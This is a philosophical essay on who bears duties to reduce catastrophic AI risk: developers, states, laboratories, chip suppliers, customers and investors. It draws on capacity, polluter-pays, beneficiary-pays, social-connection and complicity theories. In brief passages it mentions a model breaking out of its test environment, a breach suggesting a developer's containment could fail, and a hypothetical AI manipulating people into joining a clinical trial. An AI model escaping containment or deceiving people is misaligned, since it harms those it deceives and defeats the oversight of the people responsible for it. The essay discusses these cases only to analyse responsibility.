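Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI. They begin with two inventions that could prevent more deaths if they were shared. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that made complicated births much safer, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free.

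Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe three ways a capable actor can acquire duties. Some philosophers hold that human rights impose duties on states first, and that when a state fails or is unable to act, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. Others hold that everyone has these duties from the start, as imperfect duties to do a fair share. On that view, people who control a technology may have to act first because they are well placed to do so. The third argument doesn't depend on rights. It resembles Singer's weak principle, but it covers achieving something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice as well as preventing harm.

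These arguments are about sharing benefits, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the control of risks separately, but their reasoning about capacity applies to risks fairly well. Most people think it more urgent to save lives than to spread prosperity, so if being well placed can create a duty to share a useful machine, it can surely create one to help prevent mass death. Suppose the university laboratory finds a cheap way to check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's safeguards. Publishing it would be a small burden on the researchers, and the 30-person firm could use it the next day. If they kept it secret to sell as a consulting service, they would be acting like the Chamberlens.

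The company that controls a beneficial technology is best able to share it, but with AI risk, the actor best able to make a model safe is usually the developer that built it. If duties depended on capacity alone, most of the work would therefore fall to the creators. Outsiders would have a duty only where they could do something that developers can't do, or can't do as well.

### Five kinds of capacity

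An actor can have one kind of capacity and lack another. The table ranks the four invented actors on money, technical skill, legal power, information about dangerous systems, and trust, meaning how readily others would believe what they say about a danger. The ranks are rough judgments, and 1 is the highest.

| Actor | Money | Technical skill | Legal power | Information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
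| Mid-sized state | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| University laboratory | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 30-person firm | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Private citizen | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

No single actor has the greatest capacity of every kind. The state can compel companies in its own market to disclose their test results but may not understand the results, while the laboratory would understand them but has no power to demand them. People would probably believe the laboratory over the firm, which has a product to sell, though less readily once they learned that a developer gives the laboratory's researchers free access to its models.

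The ranks don't show how large the gaps are. The firm ranks second to the state in money, but the state has thousands of times more. The firm's four second places also make it look moderately good at everything except winning trust, when its real strength is its complete control and knowledge of one product. An actor can also gain information through bad luck. Hugging Face was able to warn the public in July because it was the victim.

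Some kinds of capacity can be exchanged for others. A state with money can hire technical staff, though this takes time. Trust is harder to buy, and trying to buy it can destroy it, as when a developer funds the laboratory that is supposed to criticise it. Often actors have the capacity they need only when they work together. A state and a trusted laboratory could together require a test, carry it out and publish a result that people believe, but neither could do all of that alone. Asking which single actor is best placed would overlook this combination, and each has a reason to seek out the other.

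### Who does the work and who pays

Ballivian reports Miller's criticism that the capacity principle combines two factors, how effectively someone can help and how much helping would burden them. The most effective helper may not be the one who would be burdened least. If a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach might have an injured shoulder that a rescue would ruin, while a slightly weaker swimmer would only get wet. If both would probably reach the child, the weaker swimmer should go.

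With AI, whoever can reduce the risk most effectively can often do the work while whoever can best bear the cost pays for it. A laboratory might test a model better than anyone in government, but three months of testing would take its researchers away from the publications their careers depend on. It therefore makes sense for the laboratory to do the testing and the state to pay for it.

The ability-to-pay principle is the second half of that arrangement. In Caney's version, the wealthy should bear the burden, and their duty should increase with their wealth. The principle is justified by fairness among the people who pay, and it would apply even if nobody needed rescuing. A bill of $1,000 might make the schoolteacher give up her summer holiday, while a millionaire would hardly notice it. Kingston observes that people who support progressive income tax already accept this reasoning within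 their own country.

He also warns that the choice of measure makes a big difference. Suppose two states each have a national income of $500 billion, but one has 10 million inhabitants and the other has 100 million, so average incomes are $50,000 and $5,000. Measured by national income alone, the states can pay equally. If the first $4,000 of each person's income is exempt, the small state has $460 billion left to count and the large one has $100 billion, so the small state should pay 4.6 times as much. The exemption seems right, since a state's ability to pay should not include money its citizens need to live.

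In climate ethics, McLaughlin defends ability to pay and treats that exemption as a separate principle, which justifies emissions that people need for subsistence. He adds that wealth can serve as a proxy for historical responsibility for climate change. Such a proxy is less useful for AI, because anyone can look up which companies built the frontier models.

Caney also takes history into account by revising his principle so that people whose wealth arose unjustly owe more than equally rich people whose wealth did not. Both groups can object that taxes discourage growth and restrict liberty, but only the second can add that they came by their money justly. The revision makes little difference to the schoolteacher, who earned her salary by teaching, but it makes more to someone who grew rich by selling AI systems without the safety tests they needed.

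### Ability among other principles

Persson and Hedlund take five principles for dividing responsibility from the debate about climate change and apply them to guiding AI in a good direction:

- **Effectiveness** gives responsibility to whoever will achieve most with it. This probably means large companies, influential international organisations and the governments of powerful countries, but they leave open whether it is effective to involve individuals at all.
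- **Equality** can mean that everyone has the same responsibility, or that people divide responsibility in whatever way spreads AI's risks and benefits most evenly.
- **Desert** usually depends on what people have already done. Persson and Hedlund adapt it to the future by giving more responsibility to those who are creating risks or potential benefits.
- **Need** they interpret as vulnerability to AI's effects. Vulnerable people could have less responsibility, as poor countries often do in climate ethics, or they could have more, so that they gain a say.
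- **Ability** includes knowledge, money, control and political influence.

One argument is that ability matters whichever principle people prefer for sharing the burden. Someone who cares only about equal results still needs capable people to bring them about, and no principle can require people to do what they can't. This is convincing, but it shows only that ability limits duties and serves as a means to other ends. Defenders of ability would also need to show that it creates a duty by itself and that the rich should pay more.

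Some of the principles also work differently when the danger is a catastrophe. Vulnerability hardly distinguishes people if everyone would die, but it still matters in smaller disasters. For example, an engineered disease would harm a poor country with few hospitals more than a rich one.

Persson and Hedlund also argue that responsibility must come with influence. For example, it would be irrational and unfair for an annual meeting to make its board responsible for the organisation's finances but forbid it to take any financial decisions. They conclude that excusing weak or vulnerable groups from responsibility, though it looks kind, gives others an excuse to exclude them from decisions. If there are good reasons for such groups to have more responsibility, the groups should try to become more able, and everyone else should help them.

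There is at least one good reason to help more people understand catastrophic AI risk: a danger to everyone should not be left to the judgment of a few experts. A laboratory could teach civil servants how to read a safety test, and the state could publish the results in language a schoolteacher can follow. The teacher would not become an expert, but she would be better able to judge a candidate who promised to regulate AI.

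### Is it fair to the able?

A researcher who spent ten years learning to test AI models might resent being told that her skill gives her a duty that lazier people escape. Persson and Hedlund admit that this complaint has some intuitive support. They reply that responsibility is a burden but also brings influence and can be an honour. That may console a scientist on an advisory board, but it is a weak answer to someone who is only asked to pay.

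A better reply is that others can pay the skilled person for her work. A doctor on a plane should treat a passenger who collapses, because nobody else on board can. It doesn't follow that she should pay for the drugs, or work without wages if she has to treat passengers for a year. Her skill is a reason for her to do the work, but it doesn't settle who should bear the cost. Some unfairness remains only when nobody will pay and the work cannot wait.

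The principle may also reward people for staying incapable. The 30-person firm has no safety staff. If it hired some, they might find that its model could help somebody make a nerve agent, and the firm would then have to pay to fix it. A manager could decide it is cheaper not to know. A government could close its AI testing body and then use its lack of expertise as an excuse not to regulate.

"Ought implies can" does not excuse an actor that lacks an ability it should have acquired. A lifeguard who never learned to swim can't be expected to save anyone today, but he should have learned before he took the job. Likewise, the firm should have developed the ability to test, because it chose a business in which it could foresee the need for testing. The schoolteacher never took on such a role, so she does not have to retrain as a computer scientist. An actor's capacity should therefore include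 abilities that its role gave it reason to acquire and that it could have acquired without undue burden. It should not include everything a person might have learned, because almost anyone could become more capable of almost anything, and the duty would take over their lives.

The most serious objection is about power. If more capable people should have more responsibility, and responsibility must come with influence, then people who already have money, knowledge and political power should get more influence. Persson and Hedlund recognise this and warn against giving too much responsibility to any one group. AI developers know their own models best, so an appeal to capacity could be used to justify letting them write the rules and evaluate their own models. A state with the power to inspect every large computer in the country could use that power to spy on its opponents.

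Matching influence to the particular task avoids this problem. An inspector needs access to the model but not the power to decide whether the company may sell it. A rich taxpayer can owe a large share of the inspector's salary and still have one vote, like everyone else. Persson and Hedlund are right that it is unfair to give people a task without the powers it requires, but paying for something does not require control over it. Capacity is also only one consideration in choosing who should act. If the most capable actor is also the one that others have most reason to watch, it may be better to rely on someone slightly less capable and more independent.

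### How much cost ends the duty

Caney affirms positive duties only if they are not too demanding. In discussing the polluter-pays principle, he also says that nobody should have to pay if it would push them below a decent standard of living. An article in Confluence describes his wider concern as the "Just Target Question" of how to protect potential victims without making onerous demands on the people who should protect them.

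*Too demanding* is vague, as *Climate Change, Fundamental Interests, and Global Justice* objects. Caney does not say which kinds of burden count, or how heavy they must be to defeat a person's claim to protection. People may well think that 3% of GDP is a reasonable price for dealing with climate change, but that belief needs a justification.

One possibility is to compare the sacrifice with the good it does. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer this relative view, under which even a large sacrifice can count as minor if the gain is vast, though they note that the philosopher Richard Miller thinks the absolute size of each person's sacrifice is what matters. For AI, what the relative view requires depends heavily on how much good safety work does per dollar. Suppose the schoolteacher has savings of $100,000. If safety work saves one life in expectation for every $12,500, her savings would save eight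 people, and she should probably give nearly everything. If it takes $125 million to save one life in expectation, her savings would save less than a thousandth of a life, and she should keep her money. Both figures come from the table in the last section, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

For individuals, then, there should also be a limit on the total absolute cost. If someone asks the teacher for $10 every day, each request is trivial, but together they come to $3,650 a year. What she gives to other urgent causes should also count towards the limit, since she has only one salary. No argument fixes the exact amount, but a limit would be too high if reaching it left her unable to support her family or keep any projects of her own, and too low, given what is at stake, if it were no more than the price of a restaurant meal.

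This limit applies to duties to help, so the firm cannot use it to excuse a model that endangers other people. A bus company that can't afford new brakes must likewise keep its buses off the road. If the firm can't pay for adequate tests, it can stop selling the model. Caney's floor protects the firm's employees from destitution but does not guarantee the firm's survival.

The exact limit of the state's duty often does not matter. If its national income is $500 billion, the $100 million testing body from the last section costs 0.02% of that, so people who disagree about whether a state must give 1% or 5% can agree that it should pay for one. The limit matters more for demanding measures. If the state kept the most capable models out of its hospitals for ten years, much of the burden would fall on patients who might have had better treatment, and many of them would be among the people least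 able to bear it.

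## How causal distance from the risk changes the duty

A cloud company rents a developer 100,000 chips to train a model, and a schoolteacher pays $20 a month to use it. Neither created the model, but the company adds far more to the risk than the teacher does. How much a non-creator adds to the risk affects what kind of duty they have. People who add to a danger have a negative duty to stop adding to it, or to make up for what they added. They can less easily excuse themselves by saying the duty is too burdensome than people who merely could help.

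### From the developer to the citizen

Frontier developers decide how large a model to train, what safeguards to give it and when to release it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act bases their duties on how much computing power they use and what their models can do, not only on how people deploy those models. So in European law, building a very capable model already counts as risky.

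Suppliers of chips and computing power let developers train larger models or train them faster. A developer with the same ideas but a tenth of the chips would have to train a smaller model or take longer. Chips also have many harmless uses, such as weather forecasting, so selling them is more like selling steel than selling a bomb. A cloud company is usually closer to the risk than a chip maker because it rents out its machines for months, knows roughly how much computing each customer uses, and can cut a customer off.

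A firm that fine-tunes a model creates whatever risk its version adds. Deployers, the organisations that use a model in their work, add risk through what they connect it to. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk, while a biotech company that lets a model order DNA without supervision could add a good deal.

Researchers who publish a method add knowledge that nobody can withdraw. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper from Google, introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, and careless developers can use it as freely as careful ones. The schoolteacher adds $240 a year to a developer's revenue and perhaps some conversations to its training data.

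These actors can't be neatly ranked by how close they are to the risk. The transformer's inventors contributed a great deal to modern AI, but thousands of other people's choices separate their work from any model that might cause a catastrophe. The teacher's money goes directly to a developer, but the amount is very small.

### Three tests of causal contribution

By the *but-for* test, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (Hiller and Heitzig, 2021) argues that this test is both too inclusive and too strict. It is too inclusive because it counts a man's birth as a cause of everything he does in his fifties. It is too strict because it misses causes when there are more of them than necessary. If five people push a car off a cliff and three would have been enough, the car would still have gone over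 if any one of them had not pushed, so by this test none of them caused it.

If five people push an object that any three of them could have moved, all five are causes under the NESS (*necessary element of a sufficient set*) test, because each is necessary to some group of three that would have been enough. By the same reasoning, each of a developer's 1.5 million subscribers is a cause of its training run.

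Hiller and Heitzig prefer to measure how far an act raises the probability of the outcome:

P(catastrophe | act) − P(catastrophe | no act)

This approach treats contribution as a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. It also applies before anything has gone wrong, which makes it especially useful for deciding who should reduce a risk.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 2% if a certain training run goes ahead and 1% if it doesn't. A cloud company rents the chips to the developer. If the company had refused, there would have been a 90% chance of a rival supplying equally good ones. The run goes ahead, and the model causes a catastrophe.

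The developer passes the but-for test, because this catastrophe would not have happened if it had not decided to train the model. The cloud company probably fails the test, because the rival would probably have supplied the chips instead. The rival also fails, since it did nothing. Under this test, then, probably no supplier of chips counts as a cause, even though the developer could not have trained the model without chips.

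The NESS test gives a more sensible answer because it depends only on what actually happened. The company's chips, the developer's decision and the other conditions were together enough to cause the catastrophe, and the rest would not have been enough without the chips. The company is therefore a cause of the catastrophe, but the rival isn't.

If the company had refused to rent out the chips, there would have been a 90% chance of a 2% risk and a 10% chance of a 1% risk, which comes to 1.9%. Renting them out made the risk 2%, so the company added 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of what the developer added by deciding to train.

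| Actor | But-for | NESS | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cause | Cause | 1 percentage point |
| Cloud company | Probably not a cause | Cause | 0.1 points |
| Rival that stood ready | Not a cause | Not a cause | None |
| Schoolteacher | Not a cause | Cause, if subscriptions paid for the run | Close to none |

### "Someone else would have done it"

Hiller and Heitzig would object to the 90%. They generally refuse to let guesses about what other people would do lower anyone's responsibility, because that would make responsibility too easy to escape. Each member of a firing squad can say that another soldier would surely have shot the prisoner, but that excuses none of them. If the cloud company can't assign a probability to its rival's choice, it has to allow that the rival might have refused, and in that case the cloud company's chips added the full percentage point.

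Developers are responsible for the risk they create even if, as they argue, less scrupulous competitors or authoritarian states would build the technology in their place. If being replaceable were an excuse, every developer with a competitor could use it, and no one would count as having created a risk that plainly came from a handful of companies.

But an actor deciding what to do should still care how much its choice would reduce the risk, and 0.1 percentage points is the better measure of that. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of that size would prevent eight million expected deaths. If refusing the contract would cost the company $1 billion in profit, that is $125 per expected life saved. These numbers are invented, but they show that a supplier who would probably be replaced may still have a strong reason to refuse.

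If the rival were certain to step in, refusing would keep the company from taking part but would not reduce the risk. The company would do better to persuade the rival to join it in renting chips only to developers whose models pass an independent safety test. Competition law might prevent such an agreement, in which case both companies could ask the government to impose the condition on them.

### What weakens responsibility with distance

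Time alone does not weaken responsibility. As Hiller and Heitzig point out, someone who plants a bomb with a 50-year timer is as much a cause of the explosion as someone who sets it for five minutes. But responsibility might be weaker when the contribution is small, when other people make free choices in between, or when the contributor could not foresee the result, and these conditions tend to come with distance.

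The case for excusing small contributions depends partly on what counts as a "cause". Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, describes the view of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré that to call something a cause is to single it out as especially salient among many conditions, for instance because it is unusual or intentional. Buying one pair of shoes is not a salient condition of what happens in shoe factories, and buying one chatbot subscription is no more salient. On other theories, a purchase is a cause if it influences a company's revenue, which influences its later orders.

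The law does not always excuse small contributors either. In *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, Barry and Macdonald imagine ten people who push a rock down a hill and crush a car, though any five of them could have moved the rock. The ten can be jointly and severally liable, which means that the car's owner may claim the whole cost from any of them. The example shows that a contribution can count even if it made no difference alone, though it would be absurd to make the teacher pay the whole cost of AI safety.

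The size of a contribution is also not always a good guide to the risk it adds. Hiller and Heitzig note that warming the planet past a certain temperature can cause an ice sheet to melt irreversibly, so equal amounts of carbon dioxide don't always do equal damage. AI may have similar thresholds. If a model can help design a pathogen only above a certain size, the last thousand chips used to train it could add more risk than the first ten thousand.

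Free choices by other people seem to matter more. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not responsible for a stabbing, because the buyer chose to commit it. People could hardly do business or publish research if they had to answer for everything others did with the results. But the shopkeeper would be responsible if the buyer had announced his plans. Hiller and Heitzig describe a person who can load a gun and pass it to someone else, who then decides whether to fire at an innocent victim. The second person chooses freely, but can kill the victim only because the first person loaded the gun and handed it over.

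If another person's free choice always removed responsibility from those who made the harm possible, developers would have none for misuse, such as a terrorist's use of a model to make a weapon. In accidents and loss of control, it is the model's own behaviour that comes between the developers' actions and the harm. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers think today's AI systems cannot bear responsibility, since they lack freedom and the ability to act for reasons. If so, a model's "choice" to break out of its test environment does not relieve the people who built, supplied or deployed it of responsibility.

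Lack of foresight is the best of these excuses. The Google researchers of 2017 were trying to improve machine translation and could hardly have predicted swarms of AI agents attacking other companies. Barry and Macdonald think people can be responsible for a harm they never intended if they could reasonably have foreseen it and could have avoided contributing without giving up much. Foreseeable harms include those people could have learned about with reasonable effort, so the cloud company can't avoid responsibility by not asking what its largest customer is training.

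The excuse that nobody could have foreseen a risk also stops applying once the risk is known. A laboratory that today publishes a method for making agents cooperate knows how 700 of them behaved in July. Even a valid excuse for past conduct doesn't always remove a duty to help afterwards. If a guest knocks over a lamp that nobody could have known was faulty, and the curtains catch fire, he isn't to blame, but he should probably be the first to reach for the extinguisher.

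Barry and Macdonald also distinguish how stringent a responsibility is from how demanding it is. A responsibility is stringent if actors cannot easily justify ignoring it by pointing to what they would lose, and demanding if it requires a great deal of them. Having contributed only a little to a risk mainly makes the duty less demanding. The duty is more stringent if the actor clearly foresaw the harm and few other people's choices came between the actor's conduct and that harm. If a firm discovers that its fine-tuned model can help make nerve agents, its duty is very stringent but may not demand much work, since it only has to stop selling the model.

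### Making the polluter pay

The polluter-pays principle would require those who contribute to a problem to pay for dealing with it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted it in 1972 to decide who should pay for preventing and controlling pollution, and people have since extended it to compensation for damage. It seems fair that a factory should not keep its profits while people downstream lose their fish. The principle also gives the factory a reason to pollute less.

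A duty that covered only harm already done would not yet bind anyone, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Waiting for one would not help. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that no one can sue after human extinction, and that even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the companies responsible and exceed any plausible insurance. The EU's new product-liability directive does not solve this problem, although Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that from December the directive will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective AI software.

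Suppose a training run adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. At $5 million per life, the harm would be $50 trillion, so the expected harm is $500 billion. A developer worth $1.5 trillion, roughly what investors valued Anthropic at, cannot lose more than that. Its expected loss is at most $15 billion, or 3% of the expected harm, and other people bear the rest.

The principle therefore has to cover risk created as well as harm done. In this example, the developer would owe $500 billion whether or not the catastrophe happened. That would probably stop the run, which would be the right result if the 1% were correct, but nobody can measure the 1%.

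One answer is to wait for a small harm that reveals a large risk. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The article treats this as a near miss for a much larger catastrophe and proposes liability for both the injuries and the uninsurable risk. The breach of Hugging Face might be a real example. Paying only for the damage to a few dozen servers would cost OpenAI very little, but the breach suggested that its containment could fail in much worse ways. A court would still have to guess how much worse, but it would have some evidence.

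Suppliers, deployers and customers would also owe something if they contributed to the risk. Nobody could calculate how much each of them owes, but a government could tax the computing power used in large training runs, much as some governments tax fuel at the refinery instead of taxing each car's exhaust. Cloud companies would pass the tax on to developers, who would pass it on to customers. A schoolteacher might then pay $22 a month for her chatbot instead of $20, with the extra $2 being her payment for her part in the risk.

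Such a tax would be crude. Two developers that used the same number of chips would pay the same even if one had much better safeguards, unless the government gave a rebate for passing a safety test. Researchers who publish methods would pay nothing, because they sell nothing the tax could apply to. The tax would also miss whatever people owe other than money.

### Young's social connection model

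The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that looking for culprits was the wrong way to approach some problems. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) considers the sweatshops that make much of the world's clothing. The American retailer J.C. Penney, for example, bought clothes through an American importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter, which hired a local contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. Factory owners who break the law deserve punishment, but they can say with some truth that competition leaves them little choice about wages, and shoppers can say that they never hired anybody.

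Young calls the usual approach the liability model, because it traces a harm to particular people who caused it voluntarily and knowingly. She wants to keep it for crimes such as beating workers and add a *social connection model*, under which everyone who contributes to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. Under this second model, finding one person guilty does not clear the others, and people have to question practices they take for granted, like the fashion industry's constant demand for cheap new clothes. The aim is to change what happens next, which no shopper can do alone, so people can fulfil this responsibility only by acting together.

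Sharing responsibility does not mean sharing it equally. Carnegie Council's summary of a talk by Young lists four parameters that help people decide where to put their energy, and all four apply to AI:

- **Power** is the capacity to change the process. A cloud company that can refuse to rent out chips has much more of it than a subscriber.
- **Privilege** belongs to people whom the present arrangement favours, and it often gives them the means to act even when they have little formal power. A well-paid engineer at a chip company can afford to speak up.
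- **Interest** is what people stand to gain from change. Young thinks victims share responsibility too, partly because they know most about what is wrong.
- **Collective ability** comes from belonging to a group that can already organise. The schoolteacher has little influence alone, but her union may have 50,000 members and a lobbyist.

Young's model fits AI imperfectly. It is about structural injustice, in which ordinary, accepted behaviour puts large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while giving others opportunities. Paying for a chatbot is ordinary, and people who get little from AI face the same danger as those who grow rich from it. But sweatshops involve thousands of firms, each with little freedom to act differently, whereas a few identifiable companies train frontier models. The liability model can therefore assign more of the responsibility for AI risk than it can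 for harms in the clothing industry.

Buddeberg argues most directly for applying Young's model to AI. She compares sweatshop workers with the people who label data for AI systems, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, who often work very long hours on short contracts for wages at or below subsistence level. Users benefit from this work, but most know nothing about it. She wants workers to organise across borders and citizens to press for stricter rules and higher taxes on AI companies. Citizens are responsible both as users and as members of a political public.

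Her argument is mostly about injustice. She mentions catastrophe only briefly, citing military AI, artificially created viruses and the need to slow development so that people do not lose control of it. She says the duty to fight injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success, because collective action can at least stop injustice from growing and keep people aware of it. This is plausible for underpaid workers, who are being wronged now, but less so for catastrophic risk, where the reason to act is to make the catastrophe less likely. Someone who knows that a protest will not lower the risk at all may still want to join it, but needs another reason.

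Gunnemyr argues that taking part in a harmful process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. He imagines scientists who have been cut off from the world economy for years and who invent something that would greatly improve conditions in garment factories with little burden on anyone. They should surely share it, even though they have taken no part in the garment trade. Garment workers do take part, but those who would lose their families' only income by joining a union have no duty, all things considered, to join. Gunnemyr therefore treats the duty as a weighty reason that other duties can outweigh. He traces it to more basic facts about people, including whether they caused the injustice, gain from it or can do something about it.

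His criticism seems right. He also notices that Young makes capacity the main guide to what participants should do but denies that capacity alone could make anyone responsible. It is hard to see why capacity should matter so much for one question and not at all for the other. Her model is still useful for showing people that they have some connection to a distant problem, but it can't be the only source of their duties.

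### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

People often complain that responsibility disappears when everyone shares it. In a shared office kitchen where washing up is everyone's job, for example, the dirty cups pile up. Developers might also welcome a theory that also holds their customers responsible, because they would then share the responsibility instead of bearing it alone.

Young keeps the liability model alongside her own, so developers can still be held liable. A careless developer cannot use the teacher's subscription as a defence, just as a factory manager who has workers beaten cannot use a shopper's purchase as one. Young also thinks that people who are blamed tend to look for someone else to blame, so asking them to help without accusing them may achieve more. That may be true of the teacher, but a cloud company with a billion-dollar contract and good reason to suspect what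 its customer is building has a weaker claim to be spared accusation.

In *Power and Responsibility*, Schiff worries instead that Young includes too few people. Schiff thinks that by tying responsibility to power, Young leaves out the victims of injustice and so treats them as outsiders. This misreads Young, who says explicitly that sweatshop workers share responsibility for fighting sweatshops. But Schiff also asks how people can become more able to respond, which is a good question to ask about countries with no AI industry, since they face the risk and have little say over it.

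Dirty cups in a shared office are a harder problem. Reminding everyone that they are responsible won't get the cups washed, but a rota might. Everyone in the office can owe it to the others to help set up a rota and take their turn. Karl-Otto Apel similarly describes a shared responsibility for making sure that somebody is given the task. A schoolteacher doesn't have to inspect AI models, but she should support candidates who would give an agency that job and the money to do it.

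Deciding who should do what takes knowledge as well as goodwill. Erck argues in *Taking responsibility responsibly* that people who look forward instead of assigning blame still have to understand what is causing a problem, or they may make it worse. If the main danger comes from developers racing each other, the agency should try to slow them all down together. If it comes from models that anyone can download and alter, slowing the leading companies could leave most of the danger in place. Young's parameters of power, privilege, interest and collective ability don't establish which danger is the main one or how much each party should do. A cloud company that wanted to do very little could consider all four carefully and still decide that a small donation was enough.

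## How ties to the developers change the duty

Some philosophers think that ties to a developer create duties beyond those that come from adding to the risk. These ties include benefiting from what the developer does, taking part in it, and belonging to the same country, profession or industry. For example, a cloud company that rents chips to a developer earns money from the contract, its engineers may spend months helping the developer's staff, and both companies are probably American.

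People with close ties to the developers also tend to have money, skills and influence, so it is easy to mistake a duty that comes from these advantages for one that comes from the tie. To isolate the tie, we can compare two people who are equally able to help and have the same effect on the risk, only one of whom has the tie. If she owes more, the tie creates a duty. If they owe the same but she ought to act first, the tie only determines who goes first in acting on a duty they both already have.

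### Benefiting from a danger

According to the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gain from a wrongful harm owe something to its victims even if they did nothing to cause it. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, which defends the principle against its critics, collects several reasons to accept it. One is that the gain is like a mistaken payment. If a bank puts a stranger's wages into a man's account, he has to return them once he finds out, even though he did nothing wrong. The philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people contradict themselves if they condemn an injustice but refuse to undo any of it because they gained from it. The principle can also apply to people whose own contribution to the harm is too small to trace.

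The duty that comes from profiting is to give up some or all of the gain, so someone who gained $500 cannot owe more than $500 on this ground. That limit suits people who did not seek the gain, such as a schoolteacher who owns shares in a developer only because her retirement fund's manager picked them. But someone who buys Anthropic's shares after reading Amodei's warnings has pursued the profit knowing about the danger. If the company is acting wrongly, she has helped to fund the wrongdoing, and giving up her profit may not be enough.

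How much someone has gained depends on what her position is compared with. Suppose the teacher's chatbot costs $20 a month and is worth $50 to her, so she gains $30. Butt would compare her position with the one she would have had if everyone had treated everyone else justly. Developers might then have moved more slowly, leaving her with an older chatbot worth $45, so she gains only $5 a month from their haste. *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* proposes that people can also benefit when something causes them to be in a good state, even if they would have done better otherwise. Its example is white-owned businesses that profited under apartheid but claimed they would have earned more without it. By that measure, the teacher's whole $30 could count. The lower figure seems fairer, because any wrong the developers did was in how they built the chatbot, not in selling teachers something useful.

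Philosophers disagree about the principle that beneficiaries should pay. *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects it, whereas *Benefiting from Unjust Acts and Benefiting from Injustice* (2017) would extend it beyond gains from unjust acts. The extension could matter for AI because a race between companies might be unfair to the people it endangers even if no company acts unjustly by keeping up.

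### Gains from a harm that has not happened

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, as under polluter pays, there are no victims to compensate until a catastrophe happens, but beneficiaries may still have a duty to help prevent one. Suppose a builder leaves the fire doors out of a block of flats, which lets the landlord offer the café on the ground floor a lower rent. Two years later, the café's owner learns that the doors are missing. There has been no fire, but she should surely put some of what she saved toward fitting them rather than keep it to compensate the victims of a future fire.

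*Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* discusses a law firm that makes it harder for women to win promotion. The men there benefit from a better chance of promotion even if they never get it. If that can be a gain, a higher chance of dying can presumably be a loss to the people who bear it. Edward Page also applies the beneficiary pays principle to prevention. He argues that rich states should pay much of the cost of protecting forests because their citizens grew wealthy from activities that contributed to climate change.

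If the builder is still in business, however, the café owner can reasonably reply that the builder should pay first. Defenders of beneficiary pays usually describe cases in which the wrongdoer has disappeared, and *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* suggests that the duties of living contributors may outweigh those of people who merely benefited. Since the frontier developers are still in business, an unsought benefit mostly helps determine who should pay next if the developers cannot or will not pay enough.

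### Investors and customers

Investors gain the most. If one of Anthropic's models caused damage far beyond the company's $1.5 trillion value, shareholders would lose their shares, but the law would not normally make them pay for the rest of the damage. They therefore keep the profits if the gamble succeeds, while other people bear most of the loss if it fails. This advantage comes from the risk itself, not just from selling a good product, so it is a plausible reason to charge large investors more than equally rich people who own, say, farmland.

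A tax or safety levy on the developers would do this without anyone having to find the shareholders, since it would come out of their profits. The teacher would pay too, but very little. If her fund holds $100 of Anthropic's shares for her, she owns about one fifteen-billionth of the company, and if the shares doubled, she would have $100 of profit to give up.

The 30-person firm is a purer beneficiary than either, because it could not exist without the developer's model and pays nothing for it. If the developer kept the model free by skimping on safeguards, part of the firm's profit comes from that skimping, and it would be fitting for the firm to give up that part by spending it on tests.

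### Complicity without making a difference

*Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz 2023) compares two shoppers considering embroidered dresses made by slaves. Aisha is at a mall cart whose owner might notice one lost sale. Carla is at a branch of a national chain that will order the same number of dresses whatever she does. If the only thing that mattered were whether a purchase made a difference, a shopper who hated slavery would do better to buy from the chain. Most people would find that absurd and would think both shoppers complicit if they bought the dresses, meaning that they share in someone else's wrong.

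Katz draws on the account of complicity in Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). On this account, an act is complicit if it is voluntary, it contributes causally to another agent's wrongdoing, and the person knew or should have known that it would. The contribution need not change the outcome, as long as it could have done so if things had gone a little differently, for example if most other customers had stayed away. Carla's purchase meets these conditions, but Katz thinks it contributes so little that complicity can't show that such purchases are usually wrong all things considered.

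The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases accountability on intentions instead. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) sets out and criticises his Complicity Principle, under which people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference they make. In one of his cases, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result, but every crew contributed to a shared goal. According to Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, such accountability calls for regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps for active support for peace with Germany after the war. When the harm is still a risk, the equivalent would be to object, refuse some of the work or help to make it safer.

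Kutz's principle fits employees much better than customers. As Katz points out, a shopper wants a dress, whereas the chain's staff work together to profit from selling dresses. Likewise, the teacher wants help with her lesson plans and has no stake in whether the developer trains a larger model next year. People who buy shares for themselves do want the company to grow, so they are more like its staff. The table shows how both accounts apply, assuming the developer is acting wrongly.

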